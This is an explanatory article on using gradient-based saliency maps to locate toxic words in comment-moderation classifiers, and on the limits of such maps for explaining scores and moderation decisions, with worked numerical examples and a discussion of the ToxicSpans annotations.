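# Gradient-based saliency for locating toxic words in text classifiers, and how far it explains moderation decisions

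## What a toxicity classifier does and what a saliency map is meant to show

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores how likely a text is to be toxic, which in this field means rude, abusive or hateful. News sites and platforms use the scores to warn people before they post, to hold comments back until a moderator has read them, and to choose what moderators read first. The score applies to the whole comment and does not show which words produced it. Gradient-based saliency is a method meant to identify those words. It uses a derivative to measure how strongly the score responds to small changes in the numbers that represent each word, and gives each word a saliency score based on that measurement. The saliency scores for a whole text form a saliency map, which software usually displays as coloured highlights over the comment.

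The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has run since 2017. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) puts its peak traffic at 500 million requests a day and identifies 241 papers that use or study it. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. The alternatives include Detoxify, an open model trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, OpenAI's moderation service, and "guard" models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which take a written policy as part of their input. Outsiders have never been able to compute gradients for Perspective, because that requires the model's parameters and Jigsaw provides only scores. Research on saliency for toxic words therefore mostly uses open models.

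### From comment to decision

One of those models comes from Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*. They trained BERT, a general language model that Google released in 2018, to classify comments by Wikipedia editors. One of the classifier's mistakes was to label the compliment "kobe is the best fuckin player ever" as toxic.

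Before the model can process that comment, a tokeniser cuts it into tokens. Common words stay whole, while rarer ones are split into pieces. For example, "fuckin" becomes "fuck" and "##in", where the hash signs mark the continuation of a word. The model then looks up each token in a table and replaces it with an embedding, a list of numbers. *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas, 2014) describes a small table of this kind, with 29,493 vocabulary entries and ten numbers for each. The numbers start out arbitrary, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the model.

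The embeddings pass through layers that combine information from different positions, so the numbers at "fuck" also come to depend on "best" and "player". The last step reduces everything to a single number, the logit, which can take any value. A fixed S-shaped function then converts the logit into a probability between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, a logit of 2 becomes about 0.88, and a logit of 4 becomes about 0.98.

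The classifier only outputs a score, so someone has to choose a decision threshold and what happens to comments above it. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* explains that the default threshold in the commenting software Talk is 0.8. A commenter whose text scores higher gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scores above 0.8, the software withholds it and queues it for a moderator, who sees the score and accepts or rejects the comment. A site with a threshold of 0.9 would publish some comments that a site using the default would withhold, even though the classifier gave them the same scores on both sites.

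Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a set in which half the comments were toxic. Real comment sections don't have that proportion, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80 per cent chance that the comment is toxic. They also found researchers applying cut-offs such as 0.7 with little justification, and often without reporting them. Perspective did not take into account who was speaking to whom. It processed only the first 501 characters of each text, so an insult after that point could not affect the score, even if it could lead a moderator to remove the comment.

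### Labels that cover the whole comment

Much of the research uses Civil Comments, which TensorFlow's dataset catalogue describes as an archive of comments that readers posted on about 50 English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues had crowd workers rate 1.8 million of these comments for *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). The paper defines toxicity as anything "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation". Raters chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic", and about 8 per cent of the comments were labelled toxic. The raters used Perspective's guidelines, which are looser than the paper's definition. Hartmann and colleagues note that the guidelines let a rater call a comment toxic for either its rudeness or its likely effect on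 the conversation, while the definition requires both.

Hugging Face's *civil comments* describes the published label as a value between 0 and 1 that gives the share of annotators who found the comment text toxic. If seven out of ten raters object, the comment as a whole is labeled 0.7. The label doesn't record whether the seven objected to the same word, or to any particular word.

Training uses only that number. It compares the classifier's output with the label, adjusts the parameters to narrow the gap, and repeats this over the whole dataset. Any word that tends to occur in toxic comments can therefore raise the score, whatever the word means. In Civil Comments, raters judged 28 per cent of the comments that mention homosexuality to be toxic, compared with 8 per cent of all comments, so the word "gay" predicts toxicity in these data even though it is not an insult. Harmless text can also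 lower the score. Ebert and colleagues found that just over 1 per cent of the Wikipedia test comments were automatic notices beginning "redirect talk:", and that their classifier apparently treated the phrase as a strong sign of a non-toxic comment.

### Saliency, from images to toxic comments

Image researchers had faced a similar problem, because a label such as "dog" applies to a whole photograph and doesn't show where the dog is. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took a network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs and computed the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel. A small change to a pixel with a large derivative changes the score a great deal, and they expected such pixels to lie on the object. The computation takes one backward pass through the network, and the paper notes that "no additional annotation is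 required".

Simonyan and colleagues tested this by turning the maps into boxes around objects and entering a public competition. Their error rate was 46.4 per cent, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winner, which had learned from boxes drawn by people. The gradient therefore recovered rough locations from labels that contained no location information. They also warned that a map might highlight only the most discriminative part of an object, the part that best separates its class from the others. Similarly, a map of an abusive comment may highlight one swear word but not the rest of the sentence.

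Gradients are harder to apply to text than to photographs, because a pixel can become slightly brighter but a word like "idiot" cannot change slightly. The numbers in a word's embedding, however, can vary continuously. Denil and colleagues computed gradients with respect to the embeddings, turned them into scores for words and then for sentences, and used the scores to pick the key sentences out of film reviews. A separate, simpler classifier could tell positive from negative reviews with 83.0 per cent accuracy when it had the full text, 82.8 per cent when it had only the top-ranked fifth of the sentences, and 73.2 per cent when it had a random fifth. The chosen sentences clearly held the relevant evidence, but this test could not show whether the original network had relied on them.

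*Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) gives an early example of that difference. For "I hate the movie", "hate" had a high saliency score in all three of the sentiment models tested. For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest model correctly rated the sentence very negative, but the saliency fell on the second clause and almost none of it on "I hate the movie". The same model confidently rated the second clause positive by itself, so the negative rating must have come from the first clause. Li and colleagues concluded that a first derivative may be too rough an approximation for a strongly non-linear model.

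*SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021) made toxic comments an organised test case through a shared competition for 92 teams. The aim was to help moderators review long posts faster by marking the parts that had triggered the classifier. Teams could train a model on words that people had marked, or train an ordinary classifier on whole posts and extract the words from it afterwards, which is the use saliency is meant for. Most trained on the marked words, but gradient methods have stayed in use. *MUTEX* (2026) shows moderators toxic words in Urdu using integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path. *ToxiTrace* (2026) trains Chinese-language classifiers so that their saliency falls more heavily on toxic spans, the stretches of text that make a comment toxic.

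### Three readings of a highlighted word

Someone who sees a word highlighted in a removed comment may conclude that the word is offensive, that it changed the classifier's score, or that it is why the comment was removed. Often all three are true, but not always.

In an invented example, a classifier gives the comment "As a gay man I think the mayor is an idiot" a toxicity score of 0.90, and the site holds every comment that scores above 0.8 for review. Replacing "an idiot" with "wrong" lowers the score to 0.83, which is still above the threshold. Deleting only "gay" lowers it to 0.72, and the site would have published the comment. The word "gay" therefore affected the score more than "idiot" did, though most readers would say "idiot" is the offensive word. A moderator then reviews the original comment and rejects it because the discussion was about bus timetables, a reason that doesn't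 depend on any single word.

If the software highlights "idiot", the moderator will find the map sensible and will not learn that the classifier reacts to the word "gay". A map that highlights "gay" is more accurate, even though it looks like a malfunction.

The example resembles real cases. Hartmann and colleagues recount that Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic in Jigsaw's own early evaluations. The classifier that Ebert and colleagues trained gave "This is disrespectful to gay and all other people" a probability of 0.85. They cite that sentence to show the effect of the word "gay", but "disrespectful" might have contributed too. The score alone cannot separate the two words' effects, so one would want a saliency map to do it.

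Some comments are toxic even though no single word or phrase in them is, as may happen with sarcasm, and Pavlopoulos and colleagues allowed for such posts. A saliency map still assigns a number to every token, so software that highlights the three highest-scoring words will highlight three words even in a harmless comment, such as a birthday greeting.

A derivative of the score cannot explain why a comment was removed, because the removal also depends on the threshold, the site's rules and what the moderator did. The explanation matters most to the person whose comment was removed. Xiang, MacAvaney and colleagues (2021) argue in *ToxCCIn* that explanations are especially important for toxicity detection because people can often appeal against automatic flags.

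### Plausibility and faithfulness

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, which for highlights means how well they match what people would mark. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that the field kept confusing the two, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case because people will believe it.

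It follows from Jacovi and Goldberg's paper that comparing a map's highlights with the words annotators marked as toxic tests only plausibility. They argue that people cannot judge whether a map is faithful, because if they already understood the model they would not need the map. The marked words cannot serve as the right answer either, because an explanation also has to work for the model's mistakes. In the comment about the mayor, annotators would mark "idiot", so a map that correctly showed the influence of "gay" would score lower.

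Evidence about faithfulness has to come from the model's behaviour. Researchers can delete the highlighted words and measure how far the score falls (comprehensiveness), or keep only those words and check whether the prediction stays the same (sufficiency). They can also plant a word in the training data so that it determines the label, then check whether the saliency method highlights it.

Deletion assumes that each part of the text contributes independently of the others, a weakness that Jacovi and Goldberg make explicit. Suppose that removing both "gay" and "idiot" from the comment lowers the score by 0.80, to 0.10. Removing them separately lowered it by 0.18 and 0.07, which add up to only 0.25. Most of the effect appears only when both words are removed, and there is no obviously correct way to divide it into one number per word.

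User studies measure whether a saliency map helps people make decisions, which is separate from whether it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights reveal nothing about how the model works. Good results with moderators therefore don't prove that a map is faithful.

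Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that any method would be faithful in every case, and asked instead how faithful a given method is for a given model, task or kind of input. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

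### Other sources of highlights

Gradients compete with several other ways of marking words, most of which appeared among the entries to the 2021 competition.

- Attention weights are numbers that many language models compute internally to set how much each position draws on the others, and some researchers read them directly as importance scores, though Jacovi and Goldberg cite work that casts doubt on their faithfulness.
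- LIME deletes words at random many times over, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple linear model whose weights become the highlights.
- SHAP estimates what each word adds to the output on average, across many combinations of present and absent words.
- A word list marks any term that appears on it; *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) suggests that such lists catch more of the explicitly toxic words than language models do on text from an unfamiliar source.
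- A span tagger is a model trained on comments in which people have marked the toxic words, and it learns to mark new comments the same way.

Word lists and span taggers can highlight text without using the classifier that scored the comment. If a site shows their highlights beside that classifier's score, the highlights may well fall on the offensive words, but they don't show how the classifier produced the score.

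## How gradients are turned into highlighted words

Turning the gradient of a classifier's score into highlighted words takes several steps, and the developer has to make a choice at each one. Different choices can highlight different words in the same comment, even with the same classifier. These effects are easy to see in a classifier small enough to work through by hand.

### A worked example

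Imagine a classifier that uses only the first number, or coordinate, of each token's embedding. It adds up the first coordinates, multiplies the sum by 4 and subtracts 2:

logit = 4 × (sum of first coordinates) − 2

In the comment "you are an idiot", the first coordinate is 1.5 for "idiot" and 0 for each of the other words. The logit is 4 × 1.5 − 2 = 4, which gives a probability of 0.982. Without "idiot", the logit is −2 and the probability is 0.119. No other word affects the result, so "idiot" accounts for the whole difference of 0.863, and a saliency method should identify it as the word responsible.

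### Three formulas

In the formulas below, x stands for the embeddings of the whole text, xᵢ for the embedding of token i, and f for the output, which can be either the logit or the probability. The gradient ∇ᵢf(x) contains one derivative for each coordinate of xᵢ, giving the rate at which f changes as that coordinate grows.

The gradient norm is the length of that list:

sᵢ = ‖∇ᵢf(x)‖ = √(sum of the squared derivatives)

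The gradient norm measures the fastest rate at which the output can change when the token's embedding moves a tiny distance in any direction. It is never negative, so it cannot separate words that raise the toxicity score from words that lower it. In the example, the derivative of the logit with respect to the first coordinate is 4 for every token, and all other derivatives are 0, so the norm is 4 for "you", "are", "an" and "idiot" alike. This is correct as a measure of sensitivity, because replacing "an" with an insult would raise the logit as much as "idiot" does, but it doesn't show which word is raising the logit now. Real networks respond differently at different positions, and Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) found in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* that the norm was the best guide to planted words in BERT.

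Gradient × input takes the embedding itself into account:

sᵢ = ∇ᵢf(x) · xᵢ

The dot is a dot product, which multiplies each derivative by the matching coordinate and adds the results. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this quantity as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The approximation assumes that the output keeps changing at its present rate until the embedding reaches zero. For the logit, "idiot" scores 4 × 1.5 = 6 and every other word scores 0. Removing "idiot" does lower the logit by 6, from 4 to −2, because this logit is a linear function of the coordinates. A word with a positive score appears to raise the output, and a word with a negative score appears to lower it.

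Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients, which compares the text with a baseline input b:

sᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢf(b + α(x − b)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, all the token embeddings move together in a straight line from the baseline to the real text. The integral averages the gradient over that path. The dot product of this average with the change in a token's own embedding gives that token's share of the change in output between the baseline and the text.

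Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points. If the baseline is zero and the only point is the text itself, the formula becomes gradient × input.

### Saturation and completeness

Gradient × input and integrated gradients from a zero baseline both give "idiot" a score of 6 for the logit in the example, but their scores for the probability differ widely. The S-shaped curve is almost flat at 0.982, and its slope with respect to the first coordinate is only 0.071. Gradient × input therefore gives "idiot" a score of 0.071 × 1.5 = 0.106. Removing the word lowers the probability by 0.863, about eight times as much. This mismatch is due to saturation, which means the output is so close to its maximum that small changes to the input barely move it, although a large change would.

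Saturation can also occur inside the network, where switching to the logit doesn't help. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network with two inputs whose output stops changing once the inputs add up to more than 1. When both inputs equal 1, both gradients are zero. Setting just one of them to 0 doesn't change the output either, so deleting inputs one at a time also misses their effect.

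Sundararajan and colleagues use an even simpler function, which rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient × input gives a score of 0 even though the input has raised the output by 1. In a notebook for a Stanford course, Potts (2022) gets the same 0 from gradient × input but 1 from integrated gradients. The path of integrated gradients starts at the baseline, so it passes through the rising part of the curve before the flat part.

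In the comment about the idiot, integrated gradients on the probability gives 0.863, the true effect of removing the word. This follows from a property called completeness, which Sundararajan and colleagues prove for their method:

s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ = f(x) − f(b)

The scores add up to the difference between the classifier's output for the text and its output for the baseline. In the example, the other three words score 0, so the score for "idiot" equals the whole difference.

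Developers can also use completeness to check the approximation. The score for "idiot" is 0.106 with one point on the path, 0.799 with five and 0.849 with twenty. Sundararajan and colleagues report that between 20 and 300 points usually bring the total within 5 per cent of the right value, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to compare the total with the actual change in output, and to add points if the two differ.

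Word scores that add up to the correct total may not divide it usefully among the words. Suppose the comment contains a second insult, "moron", whose first coordinate is also 1.5. The logit rises to 10 and the probability to 0.99995. Removing one insult lowers the probability to 0.982, and removing both lowers it to 0.119.

| Measure for each insult | One insult | Two insults |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, logit | 4 | 4 |
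| Gradient × input, logit | 6 | 6 |
| Gradient × input, probability | 0.106 | 0.00027 |
| Integrated gradients, logit | 6 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients, probability | 0.863 | 0.440 |
| Fall in probability if only this insult goes | 0.863 | 0.018 |

Integrated gradients gives each insult 0.440, which is half the difference between 0.99995 and 0.119. This is an average of two effects, since an insult adds 0.863 when it is the only one in the comment and 0.018 when the other is already there. No deletion lowers the probability by 0.440. Someone who read 0.440 as the effect of removing "idiot" would expect the probability to fall to about 0.56, but it falls only to 0.982.

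### Choosing the baseline

Integrated gradients requires a baseline that represents the absence of words. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend zero embeddings for text. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero, so in the limit a zero embedding represents a word with no importance, but acknowledge that a text of zero embeddings is not a valid input. In the worked example, setting a word's embedding to zero has the same effect as deleting the word, but in a real network it usually doesn't, because deletion also changes the positions of later words.

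Bastings and colleagues list several alternative baselines, including the average embedding, the token for unknown words and the mask token, which BERT's original training used to hide words. Potts fills the baseline with padding tokens but keeps the markers for the start and end of the text. Any token whose embedding is the same in the baseline and the text gets a score of 0, because the formula multiplies by the difference between the two embeddings.

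Suppose the baseline in the worked example is four mask tokens, each with a first coordinate of 0.1. On the logit, "idiot" now scores 4 × (1.5 − 0.1) = 5.6. The words "you", "are" and "an" score −0.4 each, because their coordinates are lower than the mask token's. A display would show them as making the comment less toxic, although deleting them has no effect. The scores are still complete, because they add up to 4.4, the difference between the text's logit of 4 and the baseline's logit of −0.4.

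Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the baseline's own score is near zero. This baseline would fail that check because its probability is 0.40. Gradient × input doesn't let users choose a baseline, but Shrikumar and colleagues point out that it implicitly uses zero. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) review 105 works and conclude that no method of this kind is free of such assumptions. They want researchers to report the baseline, path and other choices with the scores.

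### Logit or probability

The probability p is a function of the logit f, namely p = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)). Its derivative with respect to f is p(1 − p), so the chain rule gives:

∇ᵢp = p(1 − p) × ∇ᵢf

The factor p(1 − p) is positive and the same for every token in a text. Using the gradient of the probability instead of the logit therefore multiplies all the gradient norms and gradient × input scores in the text by the same number, which leaves the ranking of the words unchanged.

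The factor differs between texts. It is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5, about 0.018 in the comment with one insult and about 0.000045 in the comment with two. Scores based on the probability can therefore be much smaller in the comment that is more clearly toxic.

For integrated gradients, the choice between logit and probability can change the order of words within a single text. The gradient of the probability is the gradient of the logit multiplied by p(1 − p), which varies along the path and is largest where the probability is 0.5. Suppose one word raises the logit from −2 to 2 during the first half of the path, and another raises it from 2 to 8 during the second half. On the logit they score 4 and 6, so the second word ranks higher. On the probability they score 0.76 and 0.12, and the first word ranks higher, because the probability has already reached 0.88 by the halfway point.

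These rules hold for a classifier with a single logit. Many classifiers have one output for "toxic" and one for "non-toxic", and a function called softmax converts the pair into probabilities that add up to 1. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) shows that the gradient of the probability then depends on both outputs. A word that adds 3 to each output has no effect on the probability, but it can get a high score if the software differentiates only the "toxic" output. Two training runs could produce classifiers that give the same probabilities around a given text but have different saliency maps for it.

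The solution is to take the gradient of the difference between the two outputs, which behaves like a single logit. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend subtracting an input's average contribution across all outputs from its contribution to the output being explained. With two outputs, this gives half the difference between the contributions, so the ranking is the same.

Researchers disagree about whether to explain the logit or the probability. Shrikumar and colleagues prefer logits, because saturation makes contributions to a probability hard to compare across inputs. Lerma and Lucas favour probabilities for methods that average along a path, since these are less vulnerable to vanishing gradients. They accept logits for methods without this protection. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025), which deals with images, still describes the question as debated.

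Using the probability has an advantage for moderation, because the site applies its threshold to it, but a second insult can make the first one look harmless. Using the logit avoids this problem.

### From numbers to coloured words

Each embedding in the standard version of BERT has 768 coordinates, so the gradient for one token is a list of 768 derivatives. The software has to reduce them to one number. Bastings and colleagues found published work that used the Euclidean norm, the sum of the absolute values and the mean for this.

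The norm of a token's gradient and the sum of its absolute values can rank tokens differently. If the gradient is (3, 3) for one token and (5, 0) for another, the norms are 4.2 and 5, but the sums of absolute values are 6 and 5. For a gradient of (3, −3), the plain mean is 0 because the two derivatives cancel, even though the output is sensitive to both coordinates. The mean measures what happens when every coordinate rises by the same amount, and that direction has no particular meaning in an embedding, so there is little reason to let the derivatives cancel.

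The dot product also lets positive and negative terms cancel, but it is easier to interpret because it follows the direction from zero to the actual embedding. In *BERT-β*, Tan, Hu and colleagues (2021) tried a hybrid score at Yahoo that takes its size from the norm and its sign from the dot product. Their model predicts how likely a news article is to attract toxic comments, and they wanted to show editors which words were responsible.

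The scores at this stage belong to tokens, but readers expect to see whole words. If "fuck" scores 0.5 and "##in" scores 0.1, the word "fuckin" could get their sum (0.6), their mean (0.3) or their maximum (0.5). If the unsplit word "stupid" in the same comment scores 0.4, it ranks below "fuckin" under the sum or the maximum but above it under the mean.

Summing the scores of a word's pieces is the natural choice for integrated gradients because it keeps the total equal to the change in output. With gradient norms, every piece adds a positive amount, so summing tends to give high scores to rare words that the tokeniser splits into many pieces. Potts avoids this by showing a separate score for each piece.

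Displays often also rescale the scores. Potts's code subtracts the text's average score from each token's score, then divides by the length of the list of scores. Suppose four tokens score 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, with an average of 0.25. Subtracting the average makes the last three scores negative. A display that colours positive and negative scores differently will then show those three tokens as lowering the output, even though their original scores were positive.

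The last step is to decide how many words to highlight. A top-k rule highlights the k words with the highest scores. In the comment with two equal insults, a top-1 rule must pick one of them arbitrarily, and a top-3 rule must include a word with no effect. Tan and colleagues set k for each article to the number of words that human judges had marked in it. This makes sense in an evaluation, but a site that highlights new comments has no human markings to count.

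A fixed cut-off lets the number of highlighted words vary, but it works badly with scores that saturate. With a cut-off of 0.05 for gradient × input scores on the probability, the software will highlight "idiot" in the comment with one insult, where the word scores 0.106, but nothing in the comment with two, where each insult scores 0.00027.

A relative cut-off, such as half of the highest score in the comment, would highlight every insult in both. But it would also highlight at least one word in any harmless comment where some word has a positive score. Some systems then join neighbouring words into continuous spans.

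### Explaining a score and explaining a decision

A site that holds comments above a threshold of 0.5 will hold the comment with two insults. Deleting only one insult leaves a probability of 0.982, so the commenter has to delete both, even though integrated gradients gives each insult a score of 0.440, which looks large enough to matter on its own.

If the threshold were 0.99, deleting either insult would be enough, but the saliency map would be the same because its formula does not include the threshold.

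Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, raise a general objection to explaining decisions with importance scores. They show that an input can have a large effect on a model's prediction and no effect on the decision. An input with a small effect on the prediction can also change the decision. If a comment scores 0.81 and the threshold for review is 0.8, removing a word that adds only 0.02 would let the comment be published without review.

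Even scores that measured importance for the decision itself would not show which changes would reverse it. The paper gives the example of someone who is refused credit and learns that income and loan amount were the two most important factors. The applicant still does not know whether changing one of them would have been enough, whether both would have had to change, or whether credit would have been refused even then.

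Fernández-Loría and colleagues propose a different kind of explanation, a set of inputs whose change would reverse the decision and which contains no smaller set that would do the same. They build on Martens and Provost, who in 2014 explained document classifications by looking for words whose removal changed the result. With a threshold of 0.5, the explanation for the held comment is "idiot" and "moron" together. With a threshold of 0.99, each word is a separate explanation, so the commenter can reverse the decision by removing either one.

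A decision may have many such explanations, so someone has to choose which to show. Someone also has to decide what counts as removing a word. Checking every combination of words takes too long for all but short texts, so Fernández-Loría and colleagues use a heuristic search instead. But these explanations tell a commenter what would have had to be different for the site to publish the comment, which is likely to be what the commenter wants to know.

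### Interactions between words

The classifier in the worked example adds up a separate contribution from each word, so the logit can be divided exactly among the words. In ordinary language, words rarely contribute to meaning separately. In "you are not an idiot", the word "not" matters because it negates "idiot".

Two invented classifiers show how a saliency map can hide this. Let i stand for "idiot" and n for "not", with each equal to 0 at the baseline and 1 in the real comment. In one classifier, "not" cancels the insult:

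logit = −2 + 6 × i × (1 − n)

In the other, the two words make independent contributions:

logit = −2 + 3 × i − 3 × n

Both classifiers give the comment a logit of −2 and a probability of 0.119. Integrated gradients on the logit also produces the same map for both, with a score of 3 for "idiot" and −3 for "not". But deleting "not" raises the probability to 0.982 in the classifier with cancellation and to 0.731 in the additive one. In "this is not my bus", the word "not" has no effect in the classifier with cancellation but lowers the logit by 3 in the additive one. A developer therefore could not tell from this map whether the classifier had learned negation.

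Gradient × input does distinguish between the two classifiers here, but its scores are hardly easier to interpret. For the classifier with cancellation, it gives "not" a score of −6 and "idiot" a score of 0. The insult appears irrelevant because small changes to "idiot" don't affect the logit while "not" is present.

Potts's notebook includes pairs of real sentences that raise the same difficulty, such as "They said it would be great, and they were right" and the same sentence ending in "wrong". "Wrong" reverses the meaning of "great". A saliency map can reflect this by changing the number on each word, but it can't show that one word acts on another.

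Phrases can cause trouble even without negation. Suppose a classifier reacts to "shut up" only as strongly as the weaker of two signals, 1 from "shut" and 3 from "up". Sundararajan and colleagues work out a case with these numbers, and integrated gradients gives the whole effect to the input with the value 1. The highlight would fall on "shut" alone, although removing either word would eliminate the effect. A method that averages over the possible orders of adding the words would divide the effect equally. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

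They also say that their method does not address interactions between inputs or the network's logic. Bastings and colleagues note the same limitation and add that saliency scores alone can hardly explain why a deep network made a particular prediction.

### The impossibility theorem

A better formula may not be enough to make saliency scores reliable. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under three conditions, scores from a large family of methods cannot reliably show how a model responds to changes in an input unless the user knows more about the model.

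- The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model simply adds up separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the score that it would get if its own function were the whole model.
- The input can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour under consideration inside that range with simple, piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

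The theorem treats the use of a saliency score as a statistical test. A user has two hypotheses about how the output responds to an input, for example that it rises or that it falls as the input increases. The user sees the score and chooses between them. Sensitivity is the probability of rejecting the first hypothesis when the second is true, and specificity is the probability of keeping the first when it is true. Both refer to the worst case among the models that fit the hypothesis. Under the three conditions, every test that uses only the score satisfies:

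specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flipping a coin would give a sensitivity and specificity of 0.5, which already reaches this limit. The score is therefore not guaranteed to be better than guessing.

To see how this can happen in the worked example, suppose that two classifiers both give a probability of 0.982 when the first coordinate of "idiot" is 1.5, and 0.119 when it is 0. In the first classifier, the probability rises steadily up to 1.5, while in the second it peaks at 1.4 and then dips slightly. Replacing "idiot" with a milder word whose coordinate is 1.4 would therefore lower the probability in the first and raise it in the second. Integrated gradients gives "idiot" 0.863 in both, because completeness makes the score equal the difference between the probabilities at the two ends of the path. The proof generalises this by showing that, for any behaviour near the input and any score, the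 class contains a model that has both.

The theorem covers integrated gradients and SHAP, but not the plain gradient, LIME or SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several slightly altered copies of the input. It also doesn't cover gradient × input, because its scores are not complete, so in the example they add up to 0.106 instead of 0.863. The theorem rules out drawing a conclusion about the model's behaviour from the score alone. This doesn't mean that every map from integrated gradients is wrong. If the user already knows that the model is linear, the scores recover its behaviour exactly.

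Bilodeau and colleagues examined whether ordinary models are easier to interpret than the worst case. For a family of simple curves, they showed that the sign of a complete and linear score would indicate the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They also trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets and tested whether the scores revealed which direction of change would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to a given input. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Simpler methods such as the plain gradient sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

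None of these experiments used text. The theorem also extends to groups of inputs, such as all the coordinates of one token, but it concerns changes that stop short of the baseline, so it doesn't directly apply to replacing a word with the baseline itself. The example with "not" shows that integrated gradients can fail in that case too when words interact.

The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which may still be an unreliable guide to words. Bilodeau and colleagues show that it correctly indicates whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change, but replacing one word with another is not a small change. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) later proved a negative result for gradients as well, in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if, once the prediction is known, it further reduces the complexity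 of the set of functions the model could be.

If a function is linear, its gradient and prediction at one point determine the entire function. If it is known only to be differentiable, the gradient is not informative at all, because the function can have tiny, steep ripples that make its slope at one point unrelated to its values elsewhere. Gradients become informative again if the developer can guarantee that the function's slope and curvature stay within limits, or that the explanation holds throughout a region around the input. Günther and colleagues framed their analysis around tabular data, but a norm or dot product computed from the gradient at a single point cannot contain more information about the classifier than the gradient itself.

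Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on enough altered inputs to answer it. They prove that this works for testing whether an output is sensitive to an input, provided there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. The test never reports an effect that isn't there, and its chance of missing a real one approaches zero as the number of runs grows. In their example with ten pixels, detecting more than 90 per cent of real effects takes about 20,000 runs, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

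Four runs of the classifier are enough to check whether a comment with two insults falls below a threshold of 0.5 only when both are removed: one on the original, one without each insult, and one without either. Longer searches grow quickly, because there are 20 ways to delete one word from a 20-word comment, 190 ways to delete two, and more than a million ways to delete any combination. A saliency map can help choose which deletions to try first, and the classifier's new score then shows whether they had the expected effect. The result applies only to the edit tested, since deleting "idiot" may have a different effect from replacing it with "fool".

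## Comparison with the words people mark as toxic

Researchers can check a saliency map by comparing its highlights with the words people marked as toxic in the same comments. This tests the map's plausibility, and the result depends on the annotators and the overlap measure as well as the saliency method.

### ToxicSpans

The main dataset for general toxicity is ToxicSpans, which Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues (2022) describe in *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions to the Analysis*. They drew about 11,000 comments at random from the roughly 30,000 in Civil Comments that at least half of the original raters had found toxic. Three crowd workers read each comment and highlighted whatever met the Civil Comments definition of toxicity. A worker who thought that the comment was not toxic, or that the whole comment would need highlighting, ticked a box and marked nothing.

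A majority vote on each character then produced the gold spans, which count as correct. With three raters, a character needs at least two votes. If one rater marks "complete idiot", another marks "idiot" and the third marks nothing, the gold span is "idiot". If the three raters mark three different words, the comment has no gold span, even though every rater found something toxic in it.

About 5,000 of the 11,000 comments have no gold span. Some are hostile without using any particular hostile word, such as one that begins "So tired of all these Portlanders moving to California and ruining the culture". In others, the raters disagreed about which words were toxic or whether the comment was toxic.

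Pavlopoulos and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction for chance matters because most characters in a comment are harmless. Suppose two people each mark 10 characters of a 100-character comment, 5 of them the same. They agree on 90 characters, the 5 that both marked and the 85 that neither did. But two people each marking 10 characters at random would agree on about 82, so kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44.

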